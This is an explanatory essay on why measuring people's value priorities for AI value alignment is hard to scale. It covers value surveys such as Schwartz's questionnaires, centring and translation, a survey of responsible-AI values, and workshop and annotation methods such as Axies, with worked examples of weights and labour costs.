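# Limits of scale in value surveys and human-moderated value specification for AI

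## What are value priorities, and why would measuring them be hard to scale?

Value priorities are the relative importance a person gives to different values, such as privacy, fairness or sustainability. Two neighbours can both care about privacy and safety but disagree about a camera in their street because one ranks privacy higher and the other safety. Social psychologists have measured these priorities with questionnaires for decades, and technology designers draw them out in interviews and workshops. Artificial intelligence researchers came to the subject later through value alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human values. A program that plans routes or compares policy options for many people can account for their different priorities only if it has some record of them. Some of these researchers argue that the established methods cannot supply such a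 record for large populations because each method takes too much human work. Whether they are right depends on what has to be measured and which parts of the work grow as more people take part.

### Values, value systems and groundings

Definitions of a value vary more in wording than in substance. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes values as the standards or criteria that justify a person's opinions and actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines them more loosely, as abstract concepts that guide behaviour. Under both definitions, people use values to judge options.

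People differ less in which values they recognise than in how they order them. According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), this ordering forms a system of priorities that can characterise a person or a culture. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory of ten basic values underlies that questionnaire, adds that almost any action bears on more than one value, so trade-offs among competing values guide what people do. He also holds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and tend to notice them when an action would serve one cherished value but damage another. Priorities may therefore be hard to measure by asking people about them.

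A value system is a written statement of one person's or one group's priorities, either as a ranking ("efficiency, then sustainability") or as a set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formally define it slightly differently, as the order in which a person would rank the options themselves. Weights are only one way to represent that order. Several sets of weights can produce the same order, and their method treats all of them as equally correct.

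A machine cannot use a ranking or a set of weights until something connects the word "sustainability" to the options at hand. That connection is the grounding, a rule or learned function that scores each option by how far it promotes a value. Groundings can differ between people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of workload, so two colleagues who both put fairness first may still want different rotas. The same researchers assume that everyone in a society shares roughly one grounding. They defend this assumption for fields such as medicine, where values like autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings, but concede that it may not hold in a multicultural society. If it doesn't, someone has to find out what each person means by a value as well as how much it matters to them.

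Value priorities are also harder to measure because they can change with context, the setting in which people make a decision. A person might generally value freedom over safety but reverse that order during a pandemic. A driver might prefer efficiency on most roads but sustainability in densely populated areas. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the driver example but leave such switching to future work, so their present model gives each person a single set of weights.

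### A choice between two routes

The same paper gives the example of a driver choosing between a route through the city centre and the highway. The city route is slightly quicker, but congestion makes it use much more fuel. The efficiency score is the negative of travel time, and the sustainability score is the negative of a fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. This driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, so the total score is 2 × efficiency + 1 × sustainability.

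| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway scores higher overall, even though the city route does better on efficiency, the value the driver cares about more. The highway's advantage of 0.8 on sustainability is larger than its disadvantage of 0.3 on efficiency, even when efficiency counts double.

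A program that had only the driver's ranking and chose by the top value alone would have picked the wrong road. It also needs at least rough weights, because with these scores the highway remains the better choice until efficiency counts about 2.7 times as much as sustainability (0.8 divided by 0.3).

The weights mean little without the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units of the scores. If an engineer records travel time in units half as long, the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2. The same weights of 2 and 1 now give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the city route scores higher, even though the driver's priorities have not changed. A machine therefore cannot apply a respondent's report that efficiency matters "twice as much" until somebody decides what one unit of efficiency and one unit of sustainability are.

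### Three steps from behaviour to a value system

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) use "value inference" to mean the process of finding out which values people hold and how they prioritise them. They divide it into identification, estimation and aggregation.

Identification determines which values matter in a context. In the running example, a government consults citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses about COVID-19 rules. Freedom and safety would surely be on the list there, but many general human values would not. Estimation then determines how each participant prioritises the listed values. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the society, and the result depends on the ethical principle used. A utilitarian principle gives the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian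 one gives the consensus that minimises the distance to the person furthest from it.

Errors at one step in this chain carry over into later steps. Liscio and colleagues imagine a participant called Amber, whose estimated value system is far from that of her society. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the rest at all. Each explanation involves a different step, and Amber has to help find the right one. Liscio and colleagues think such involvement is unavoidable because people often haven't made their priorities explicit, even to themselves.

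The three steps leave out the grounding, which is how far a decision accords with a value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) states that value inference does not cover learning this from human examples. In the paper with the route example, the researchers take the list of values as given, learn the grounding from experts' comparisons, and then learn each person's weights from observed choices. (They call the last task "value system identification", but Liscio and colleagues would call it estimation.) A method that is claimed to remove the human work from measuring value priorities may therefore cover only some of these tasks.

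### How the claim about scale widened

In this line of work, the claim that measuring value priorities is hard to scale first applied only to human-moderated methods. When Liscio and colleagues discussed estimation in 2023, they compared two families of methods. One was Value Sensitive Design, in which designers draw out stakeholders' values through interviews, workshops and prototypes, sometimes with photographs or videos to make the setting concrete. Liscio and colleagues wrote that "the need for human moderation limits the scale" at which designers can apply it. The other family was surveys, which critics fault for not tying people's priorities to a context. Liscio and colleagues add that direct questions often yield incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. These objections concern the quality of survey answers, not how many people can give them.

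Later papers from the same group treated the two complaints separately. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) briefly restated the framework. It omitted the sentence about scale but kept the argument that people need guidance to become aware of their priorities. In 2024, Liscio and colleagues again reported that critics find value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context.

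Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used "moderation" in a new sense in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, where they wrote that learning methods for value aggregation "demand heavy human moderation". They meant that participants, with no moderator involved, must score how well every possible decision accords with every value. The work for respondents grows with the number of options multiplied by the number of values.

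The 2026 paper with the route example makes the broadest version of the claim. In its abstract, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that methods relying on "human-engineered specifications, e.g. based on value surveys" are limited in scale by "intense human moderation". Liscio and colleagues had criticized surveys for lacking context, but this abstract uses them as an example of a method that needs too many human hours. The wording has also strengthened from "human moderation" to "intense human moderation". The body of the paper doesn't return to the claim. It argues that computational representations of values are hard to engineer and easy to misspecify, which is a reasonable but separate concern. Neither this paper nor the 2023 sentence about Value Sensitive Design gives a figure for the hours required.

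More charitably, "human-engineered specifications" may refer to all the work around a survey: choosing the values, writing the items, and deciding what an answer about "sustainability" implies for fuel consumption on a particular road. The route example shows that this engineering work is real, but most of it does not have to be repeated for every respondent. To judge the claim, it helps to separate what might grow from the kinds of work that might grow with it.

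### What grows, and whose work grows with it

"Scale" can refer to the number of people whose priorities a system must cover, the number of contexts, or the number of values. The number of contexts matters because an answer about energy policy may not carry over to route choice. Comparing ten values two at a time takes 45 comparisons, and comparing twenty takes 190. If respondents must instead rate every option on every value, as in the 2025 description, fifty options and ten values require 500 ratings per person.

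The last meaning of scale is the number of revisions over time. In their 2024 paper, Liscio and colleagues follow Schwartz in treating value priorities as fairly stable, which is part of the reason they think policymakers should want to know them. In 2023, however, they wrote that priorities change over time and that the list of values itself needs updating. These claims can both be true if a person's broad ordering holds for years while the values that matter in a particular debate change. In that case, the lists and groundings would need revision more often than the individual rankings.

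The human work divides up as well:

- Design covers the choice of values, the wording of questions and the construction of a grounding. It grows with contexts and values, and hardly at all with respondents.
- Guiding participants means running sessions and helping people to reflect. Without automation it grows with every person or group that takes part. Liscio and colleagues make the same point about online deliberation, where human moderators with AI support improve the discussion but a large exercise needs a great many of them.
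- Interpreting answers costs almost nothing per person when software adds up ticked boxes. It costs a lot when an analyst has to read what people wrote.
- Checking includes verification (whether the process works as intended) and validation (whether the people concerned accept the result). Analysts can check a sample or go back to everyone. Liscio and colleagues regard the question of when the results are good enough to use as an open research problem.

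A simple formula combines these pieces. It does not come from the literature, and the figures that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

hours = contexts × revisions × (set-up hours + people × moderator hours per person)

"Revisions" means all rounds of measurement, including the first. Set-up hours cover design work and any checking done once per round. Moderator hours per person cover guiding, interpreting and any checking done with individuals.

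If a study covers ten contexts, with one round and 200 hours of set-up in each, a questionnaire that needs no moderator takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 hours of work, whether a thousand people answer it or a million. A workshop might also need half an hour of a moderator's time per participant, for example if one moderator spends five hours with a group of ten. With 1,000 people in each context, the workshops take 10 × (200 + 500) = 7,000 hours. With a million in each, they take about 5 million hours, or roughly 2,800 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. Moderation takes more time than set-up once there are more than 400 participants per context. Below that number, making set-up more efficient would save more time than making the sessions more efficient.

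On these figures, the 2023 claim about workshops looks right. The 2026 extension to surveys looks wrong if "scale" means more people, but more plausible if it means more contexts. The obvious fix for a survey that ignores context is to write a separate survey for each context. With 100 contexts and five rounds of measurement, the questionnaire without moderators would then need 100 × 5 × 200 = 100,000 hours of set-up work. Fixing the context problem therefore creates a scale problem, though for designers rather than moderators. The actual hours depend on how much of one survey its designers can reuse in the next, which the formula ignores.

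It also leaves out the respondents' own time. If a million people each complete a twenty-minute questionnaire in each of ten contexts, they spend about 3.3 million hours in total. In the 2025 paper, "moderation" refers to exactly this kind of work, although it isn't moderation in the ordinary sense.

The million-person workshop is necessary only if a system needs each user's own priorities. A ministry that wants to know how a population ranks freedom and safety can invite a sample of 1,000, which would take 7,000 hours. The designers of a personal route planner would have to ask every driver, unless they can infer a driver's weights from other drivers' answers or from the roads that driver already takes.

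## What do value questionnaires measure, and where do they need people?

A route planner's designers can survey every driver if the drivers can answer on their own, which questionnaires with fixed answers allow. It is less clear whether a machine could act on the scores. That depends partly on what the respondents rate.

### Words, portraits and moral judgements

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 56 or 57 items, depending on the version. Each is an abstract term with a short explanation, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Equality counts towards universalism, his name for concern about the welfare of all people and of nature. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes an answer scale from 7 (supremely important) to 0 (unimportant), with −1 for values that the respondent opposes. Most of the steps are at the upper end because people regard most values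 as at least mildly important.

This format works only if people have put their values into words and can report them. Schwartz later designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people who might struggle with that, including children and adults without Western schooling. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", so they don't have to name their own values. For example, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" measures self-direction, the value of independent thought and action.

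*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four versions of the Schwartz values questionnaire on how long they take and on reliability, meaning here how closely the items for one value agree with each other (1 would be perfect agreement).

| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes for 90% of respondents | Average reliability, ten values | Language versions |
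|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 | 43 |
| Portrait questionnaire, European Social Survey version | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 | 35 |
| Portrait questionnaire, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 | 36 |
| Portrait questionnaire, revised | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 | 45 |

A reliability of 0.57 is low, but Schwartz argues that the items for each value cover different parts of it on purpose. The power items, for instance, cover both wealth and authority. People's answers are also steadier over time than that figure suggests. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023; first written for the European Social Survey in 2003) reports two studies in which students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice. Across the ten values, the correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 over two weeks in Israel and from 0.62 to 0.82 over six weeks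 in Germany.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from a different theory, in which moral judgement rests on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its standard form has 30 scored items, each answered on a six-point scale. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, for example whether someone suffered emotionally. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. The questionnaire doesn't measure values such as achievement or excitement, which people pursue without considering them moral. Researchers who compare cultures seem to use it less than Schwartz's instruments. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that measured Schwartz's values and ten on moral foundations.

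### Why researchers subtract each person's average

Some respondents tick high boxes for nearly everything, while others keep to the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's ratings. In the following invented example, Ana and Ben rate four values from 1 to 6. (With a real questionnaire, the average would cover all the items.)

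| Value | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Ana, centred | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | 4 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings in each row differ, but the priorities are identical. Ana's raw rating for security equals Ben's for self-direction, although security ranks third for her and self-direction ranks first for him. Schwartz makes the correction because people act on trade-offs between values, so a researcher needs to know how important each value is relative to the others.

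Centring also loses information. If Ben really does care less about all four values, his centred scores don't show it. The scores must also add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls, which causes problems in some statistical models. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* uses the raw ratings for that reason.

### Thirty-five thousand people without a moderator

Tens of thousands of people have answered value surveys, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such surveys do not scale. More than 35,000 people in 20 countries completed the European Social Survey's values questions in 2002–3. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in close to 100 countries since 1981, has used a version with only eleven items, according to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values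 in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people.

None of this required anyone to guide the respondents' thinking. Schwartz reports that people treat the portrait questionnaire as a simple task and rarely ask questions about it. He and his colleagues simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

People did help collect the answers, though. The European Social Survey relied on face-to-face interviews for its first eleven rounds. At five minutes per respondent, asking 35,000 people the values questions would have taken about 2,900 hours, not counting travel or repeat visits. That work grows with every respondent, as a workshop moderator's does. But an interviewer who reads out portraits and records answers does not help people reflect or interpret what they mean, and a web page can do the same job. *Revision and Cross-cultural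 Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the survey is making that change. From its twelfth round, in 2025–26, respondents fill in the questionnaire themselves, online or on paper.

Some AI researchers criticise surveys without separating the different kinds of work involved. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the manual labour of compiling lists of value words and to the poor scalability of self-reports. The first objection is fair, but it concerns set-up work. The second is wrong for closed questionnaires if scale means the number of respondents. Ye and colleagues also say that self-reports are biased, which is a separate matter.

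### What one more language costs

Adding languages, by contrast, took a lot of human work. For three of the four questionnaires in the table above, Schwartz himself checked each translation. A native speaker translated the English original, and a bilingual who had not seen the original translated the result back into English. Schwartz then compared the two English versions and usually commented on about half of the items. The translators revised their text, another bilingual translated it back again, and the exchange continued until everyone agreed, which typically took three rounds. The three questionnaires have 124 language versions in total, so at that rate the checking took roughly 370 rounds of correspondence, much of it with Schwartz.

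The European Social Survey has more staff for this and takes more steps. Before it adopted its new 20-item scale, teams made trial translations into five languages, and a pilot of the whole questionnaire ran in Bulgaria and Ireland. An outside company verified the main translations. The new items all describe "this person" and use "they", so one version serves every respondent. Most of the survey's other languages have no equivalent pronoun. French translators, for example, had to write "elle" because "personne" is a feminine noun.

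Even a good translation can leave respondents unsure what an item refers to. A German household survey that adopted the same scale tested it in interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Ukrainian refugees wanted to know whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. Others were unsure which state was meant in an item about a strong state that can defend its citizens. The designers added the word "now" to the introduction and explained in a note to translators that "the state" means the one where the respondent lives. Without the interviews, the designers might never have noticed these problems, and thousands of refugees could have answered about different periods of their lives.

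After the fieldwork, statisticians check whether the answers mean the same thing in each country, a property called measurement invariance. They test it at three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same items group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires that a given increase in how strongly people hold a value raises their ratings by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance adds the requirement that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same rating on average, wherever they live. Suppose Greeks and Finns care equally about security, but Finns rate it half a point lower on average. The scalar test would fail, and comparing the two national averages would wrongly suggest that Finns care less about security.

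*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* recounts earlier work on the European Social Survey in which researchers using the 21-item scale could separate only seven of the ten values, because some neighbouring pairs had to be merged. The seven passed the metric test but failed the scalar one, so comparisons of country averages may not be meaningful. The revised 57-item questionnaire distinguishes 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it across 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions and found that it reliably measured 15 of the 19 in the vast majority of groups.

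How much this matters depends on how the survey is used. A ministry that surveys its own population in one language doesn't need to compare countries. A company that wants to rank its users' values across forty markets needs the translations and the tests, and after paying for both, it may find that it can't rely on some of the comparisons.

### A questionnaire about values for AI

Neither privacy nor transparency is among Schwartz's ten values or the 19 in his later theory, so anyone who wants to know how people rank the values in AI ethics guidelines has to write new items. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* by adapting the Schwartz Value Survey, and their account shows how much work it can take to cover one new subject.

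The researchers chose twelve values, mostly from published guidelines, wrote a plain explanation of each, and tested the wording in four pilots with a total of 320 participants. Participants did not understand "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced those terms with "safety" and "social good". Two more pilots, with 340 participants, helped them narrow 25 everyday AI systems down to four scenarios: a clinic that predicts disease, a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay loans, a marketing company that matches advertisements to viewers, and a streaming company that recommends films. The pilots collected 660 responses in all, and 1,673 people then took the survey itself.

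In the main survey, respondents picked the five most important of the twelve values for AI systems in general, rated the importance of seven values in particular scenarios, and then resolved five conflicts between values. In one, they decided whether developers should put privacy or performance first when collecting less sensitive data would make predictions less accurate.

Jakesch and colleagues gave the survey to three groups: 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, often labelling data for AI), and 175 AI practitioners. In the census-matched group, 76% put safety among their five most important values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public, and safety and performance less often. All three groups agreed that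 safety should come before autonomy or transparency when these values conflict. They disagreed most about whether fairness should come before performance, with the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaning towards fairness.

I would not build much on the practitioners' answers to the fairness question alone.

When the analysis also accounts for scenario and demographics, the practitioners' lean towards fairness over performance is too small to distinguish from chance. Only 140 of them remained after quality checks, and the researchers had recruited most of those through an open call on Twitter.

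Practitioners also rated five of the seven values as less important than the public did. They may really value these less, or they may give fewer high ratings in general, like Ben in the example above. Centring would remove the difference in either case. Asking respondents to choose five values avoided this problem because everyone had the same number of picks, so those choices are better evidence that the groups' priorities differ.

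Crowdworkers in the study answered without a moderator. Each received $2.80 for a median of eight minutes, so 755 responses cost about $2,100 in pay and took about 100 hours of the respondents' time. At the same rate, a million responses would cost $2.8 million. Some of that money would go to unusable answers, because people who answer alone do not always pay attention. Jakesch and colleagues excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, which reduced the census-matched sample from 743 to 516, a loss of almost a third.

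Spreading the scenarios across respondents kept the survey short. Seven values and five conflicts in four scenarios would make 48 questions, but each person answered only twelve. One respondent might have rated privacy for the bank and fairness for the streaming company. These answers are enough to estimate how a population rates privacy in banking, but not to work out any one person's value system for each scenario, which a personal assistant would need.

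Once the questionnaire exists, reusing it takes little work. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave the same three tasks to language models.

### Context and real behaviour

Critics such as Liscio and colleagues fault surveys for ignoring context. Schwartz left context out on purpose, because answers about a particular situation can change with the news. He cites a study of a four-item scale that sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put self-expression first. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially, though the respondents' deeper priorities presumably had not. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high.

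That is a good reason to avoid context when measuring a lasting trait, but it doesn't help a system that has to act in a specific context. In the AI survey, fairness was rated 0.18 lower for film recommendations than for bank loans, on a scale where the baseline respondent scored about 0.8. Practitioners and the public differed on fairness by about 0.06. But scenario, group and demographics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, so most of it came from differences between individuals or from noise.

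Adding context does not always require six pilots. Schwartz notes that researchers can keep the items in his questionnaires and change only the instructions, so that people answer about their work or their family. This takes much less effort than developing a new questionnaire, but it can only reorder values already on the list.

The other common objection is that answers are hypothetical and may not match what people do. The evidence is mixed. Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which 90 students in Israel divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Cooperating meant giving up a little money so that the other person received much more. Cooperation correlated with benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) at 0.38 and with power at −0.37. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the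 other three combinations of high and low ratings. Most students who rated both values high did not cooperate, which supports Schwartz's view that the trade-off between values matters.

The correlations outside the laboratory were a little weaker. In a study of 2,849 adults around Rome, voting for the centre-right rather than the centre-left in 2001 correlated −0.28 with universalism and 0.20 with security. Income, education, age and other background characteristics each correlated below 0.08 with the vote. Among 1,244 French respondents, political activism correlated 0.28 with universalism and −0.31 with security.

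These figures are respectable for social science and suggest that the questionnaires measure something real, but they are a much weaker basis for acting on one person's behalf. A correlation of 0.28 means that the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in the vote. Schwartz also chose these studies to illustrate his own theory, so they may make it look stronger than it is, and the Italian voters reported their own votes. A ministry can learn from a values survey that people who rate universalism highly lean one way, but predictions based on the survey would often be wrong about a particular voter or driver.

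Closed answers also leave out respondents' reasons. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) makes this criticism of the AI survey, and its researchers interviewed practitioners to learn how they reason through ethical dilemmas.

Interviews bring back an hour-by-hour cost that the closed questionnaire had removed.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a driver has completed the portrait questionnaire, and her centred scores are +1.0 for universalism and −0.5 for hedonism. A route planner cannot use these scores. Universalism in the 21-item version combines tolerance, social justice and concern for nature, so she may have scored high because she cares about equality rather than saving fuel. The new 20-item scale has a separate item on protecting the environment, but it measures 18 of its 19 values with only one item each.

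The numbers are also unsuitable as weights. In the route example, efficiency counted twice as much as sustainability, but centred scores have no such ratios because zero only marks the respondent's own average. If a programmer used −0.5 directly as a weight, the planner would favour routes that the driver enjoys less, although she only reported that pleasure matters less to her than most other things. For each new setting, experts have to convert the scores into positive weights that fit the planner's units of time and fuel, and the designers have to check the result against real choices.

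### Fewer questions, or better-chosen ones

Short questionnaires save time for respondents and any interviewers, and leave fewer items to translate. But they are less precise. The 21-item portrait questionnaire has an average reliability of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the revised 57-item version. This matters less for a national average, where individual errors partly cancel out, than for one person's ranking of values.

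In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as most important and D as least, those two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. About ten such sets can cover nearly all of the 45 pairs among ten values. Respondents can't rate everything highly, so the answers need no centring. Like centred scores, though, they cannot show that a person cares little about the whole list.

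Adaptive questioning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. If a respondent has put privacy above safety and safety above fairness, a program can skip the question about privacy and fairness. It can add each new value to the ranking so far by comparing it first with the value in the middle. This sorts ten values with at most 25 comparisons instead of 45, and twenty with at most 69 instead of 190. The method works only if people answer consistently. One careless early answer can put a value in the wrong half of the ranking, and the program may never ask a question that would reveal the mistake. The method also needs a screen, which is awkward for a survey that still sends out paper forms.

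Best-worst scaling and adaptive questioning make ranking values less work for the respondent, though adaptive questioning takes more programming and testing to set up. Neither method helps with choosing which values to list for a new subject, explaining them in words people understand, or connecting them to quantities such as minutes and litres.

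## Why do workshops and expert-written specifications take so much labour?

In spring 2020, Dutch residents took part in an online consultation on lifting Covid-19 restrictions. One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again and wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." A program that compares visiting rules cannot use this remark until people decide which value it expresses, what that value means in a nursing home, and how to tell whether a rule promotes it.

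Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) quote this remark in *Axies* and describe how analysts derived a value called "mental health" from the consultation. The analysts gave it three keywords (loneliness, quality of life, stress) and the goal of protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being. These would still need more work to become a rule. The table below gives a hypothetical example of how a full workshop process would treat the remark.

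| Step | In the nursing-home example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Invite residents, relatives and staff | Organisers |
| Prompt | Show a concrete proposal, such as reopening to visitors | Designers |
| Guide reflection | Ask whether loneliness would still matter more during an outbreak | Moderator |
| Code | Label the remark "mental health" | Two or more analysts |
| Reconcile | Decide whether another analyst's "well-being" is the same value | The analysts together |
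| Define the grounding | Score a rule by the share of residents who get a weekly visit | Care experts and engineers |
| Set weights | Find out how much mental health counts against safety | Participants and an interviewer |
| Test | Compare the program's choices with those of staff and residents | Engineers, staff, residents |
| Revise | Change the value, the score or the weights | Whoever did the faulty step |

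Software can send invitations and add up scores. Skilled people are needed mostly for the steps in between, to work out what participants mean.

### Getting people to say what they value

Value Sensitive Design offers methods for the early steps. Designers may write value scenarios, which are short stories about living with a technology, or hand out Envisioning Cards with questions that start a discussion. To handle disagreement, they can use value dams and flows, a method in which they avoid features that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams) and favour those that many like (the flows).

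Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues argue in *Elicitation of situated values* (2011) that ordinary interviews and surveys, which would take less labour than workshops, lack the real-life context people need to understand and express their values. For example, an older man might say in an interview that privacy matters a great deal to him, then see a sensor that alerts his daughter when he falls and find that he wants one. In photo elicitation, which Le Dantec and colleagues used in 2009, participants photograph things in their own lives and discuss the pictures with an interviewer. The photographs provide the context, but the interviewer still has to go through them with every participant.

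Some methods take even more time. Liscio and colleagues' 2023 paper on value inference mentions a study of smart-home energy systems in which researchers identified users' values through sensory ethnography, a close study of how people experience their surroundings. A research team can study a few dozen homes this way, but could hardly study a hundred thousand. The paper adds that Value Sensitive Design usually involves small numbers of stakeholders.

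Software might also be able to prompt reflection, as a human moderator does. Pommeranz and colleagues compared several social science methods in an exploratory user study and concluded that people have to reflect on how their values guide what they do. They then proposed a phone app in which people record and think about their values on the spot, and a website where those people discuss the results with the designers. The app would replace some of the moderator's prompting, but the discussion would still take the designers' time.

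*The value of values* describes three projects on ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday objects and places). Users expressed their values spontaneously, whether or not designers used special methods to draw them out, so some of the elicitation work may be unnecessary. But users' values also changed as they saw ideas, prototypes and demonstrations. This can add work, because a list of values recorded only at the first workshop may be outdated by the time the team has something to show.

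### Deciding which value a remark expresses

Coding even a small amount of text for values can occupy several experts. In *Identifying human values from goal models*, Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) coded material from Pharaon, a European project with 40 partners that develops digital services for older adults. The partners had collected requirements through workshops, interviews and questionnaires, and had summarised some of these as "emotional goals", which state how a user should feel, such as informed, safe or in touch. The researchers wanted to match 46 of these goals, from Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands, to Schwartz's values.

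Two of the five analysts first tried the method on material from Spain and discussed the results with a social scientist who knew Schwartz's theory well. All five then completed a training workshop and a mock session. Each analyst coded all the material alone, making 230 judgements in total (5 × 46). The group then held one workshop per country to settle disagreements, with the social scientist as moderator. Iqbal and colleagues do not report how many hours this took.

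The analysts needed to know the setting to link emotional goals to values. For an older adult who wants to feel informed about her health, they chose self-direction and security, because she wants to be independent and secure. For a relative who looks after her, they linked "informed" to benevolence and power, because an informed carer can help but also needs some authority to give good care. Iqbal and colleagues plan to compile a dictionary that maps emotional goals to values, but on their own evidence it would need separate entries for each role and task.

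The group settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure them, so readers cannot tell how often the five agreed at first or how much the others deferred to the expert. No one had yet asked the older adults and their carers whether the values were right.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) gives a better idea of how often coders disagree. Twelve annotators picked the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, two annotators per text, with a guide to Schwartz's ten values. Both chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Reconciling the 376 disputed texts would take about 63 person-hours if two coders spent five minutes on each. Coders would probably disagree more often about remarks from a real workshop, because two language models had already agreed on the main value of every text in this set.

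### Axies: finding the values that matter in one context

Axies, the method behind the "mental health" example, reduces the work of coding and reconciling. A few annotators read opinions about one subject and write a list of values for it, while software chooses what they read next. The method's designers think general lists such as Schwartz's are too broad for concrete decisions. They conjecture that, on energy policy, people can weigh landscape preservation against energy independence more easily than security against self-direction.

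Each annotator first works alone. The software converts every opinion, and every value the annotator has written down, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then shows the opinion farthest from everything the group has read and from that annotator's own values. After the remark about loneliness, it might skip hundreds of similar ones and show a complaint about bankrupt restaurants. The annotator adds a value, edits one or moves on, and stops after several opinions in a row lead to no changes.

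The annotators then meet to merge their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to combine them, reword them or leave them unchanged. Three lists of eleven values each contain 528 pairs (33 × 32 ÷ 2), and the first merge removes 32 of them. At the end, the group writes a defining goal for each remaining value.

Two groups of three annotators tried this on the Covid-19 consultation and on another about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Each annotator spent a little over an hour reading per subject, and the meetings lasted 105 to 120 minutes. Each list therefore took about nine person-hours, more than 60% of it spent in meetings. These hours do not include running the consultations or building the software.

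Finding the relevant values need not take longer when more people give opinions. Annotators spent an average of 69 minutes on the Covid-19 collection, which had 59,461 opinions, and 68 minutes on the energy collection, which had 3,221. Liscio and colleagues did not compare Axies with a version that shows opinions in random order, so it is unknown how much the software contributed. Annotators also decided for themselves when to stop, so they may have missed values that only a few of the 59,461 opinions expressed.

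*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compared the four lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated, from 1 to 5, how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For each subject, they rated the values written for it much higher than Schwartz's. Crowdworkers found the Covid-19 values about as clear as Schwartz's but the energy values less clear. When the crowdworkers labelled 100 opinions on each subject, they used the values written for that subject more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more about them, though agreement was low for every list. With Schwartz's values it was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached a level that statisticians call fair.

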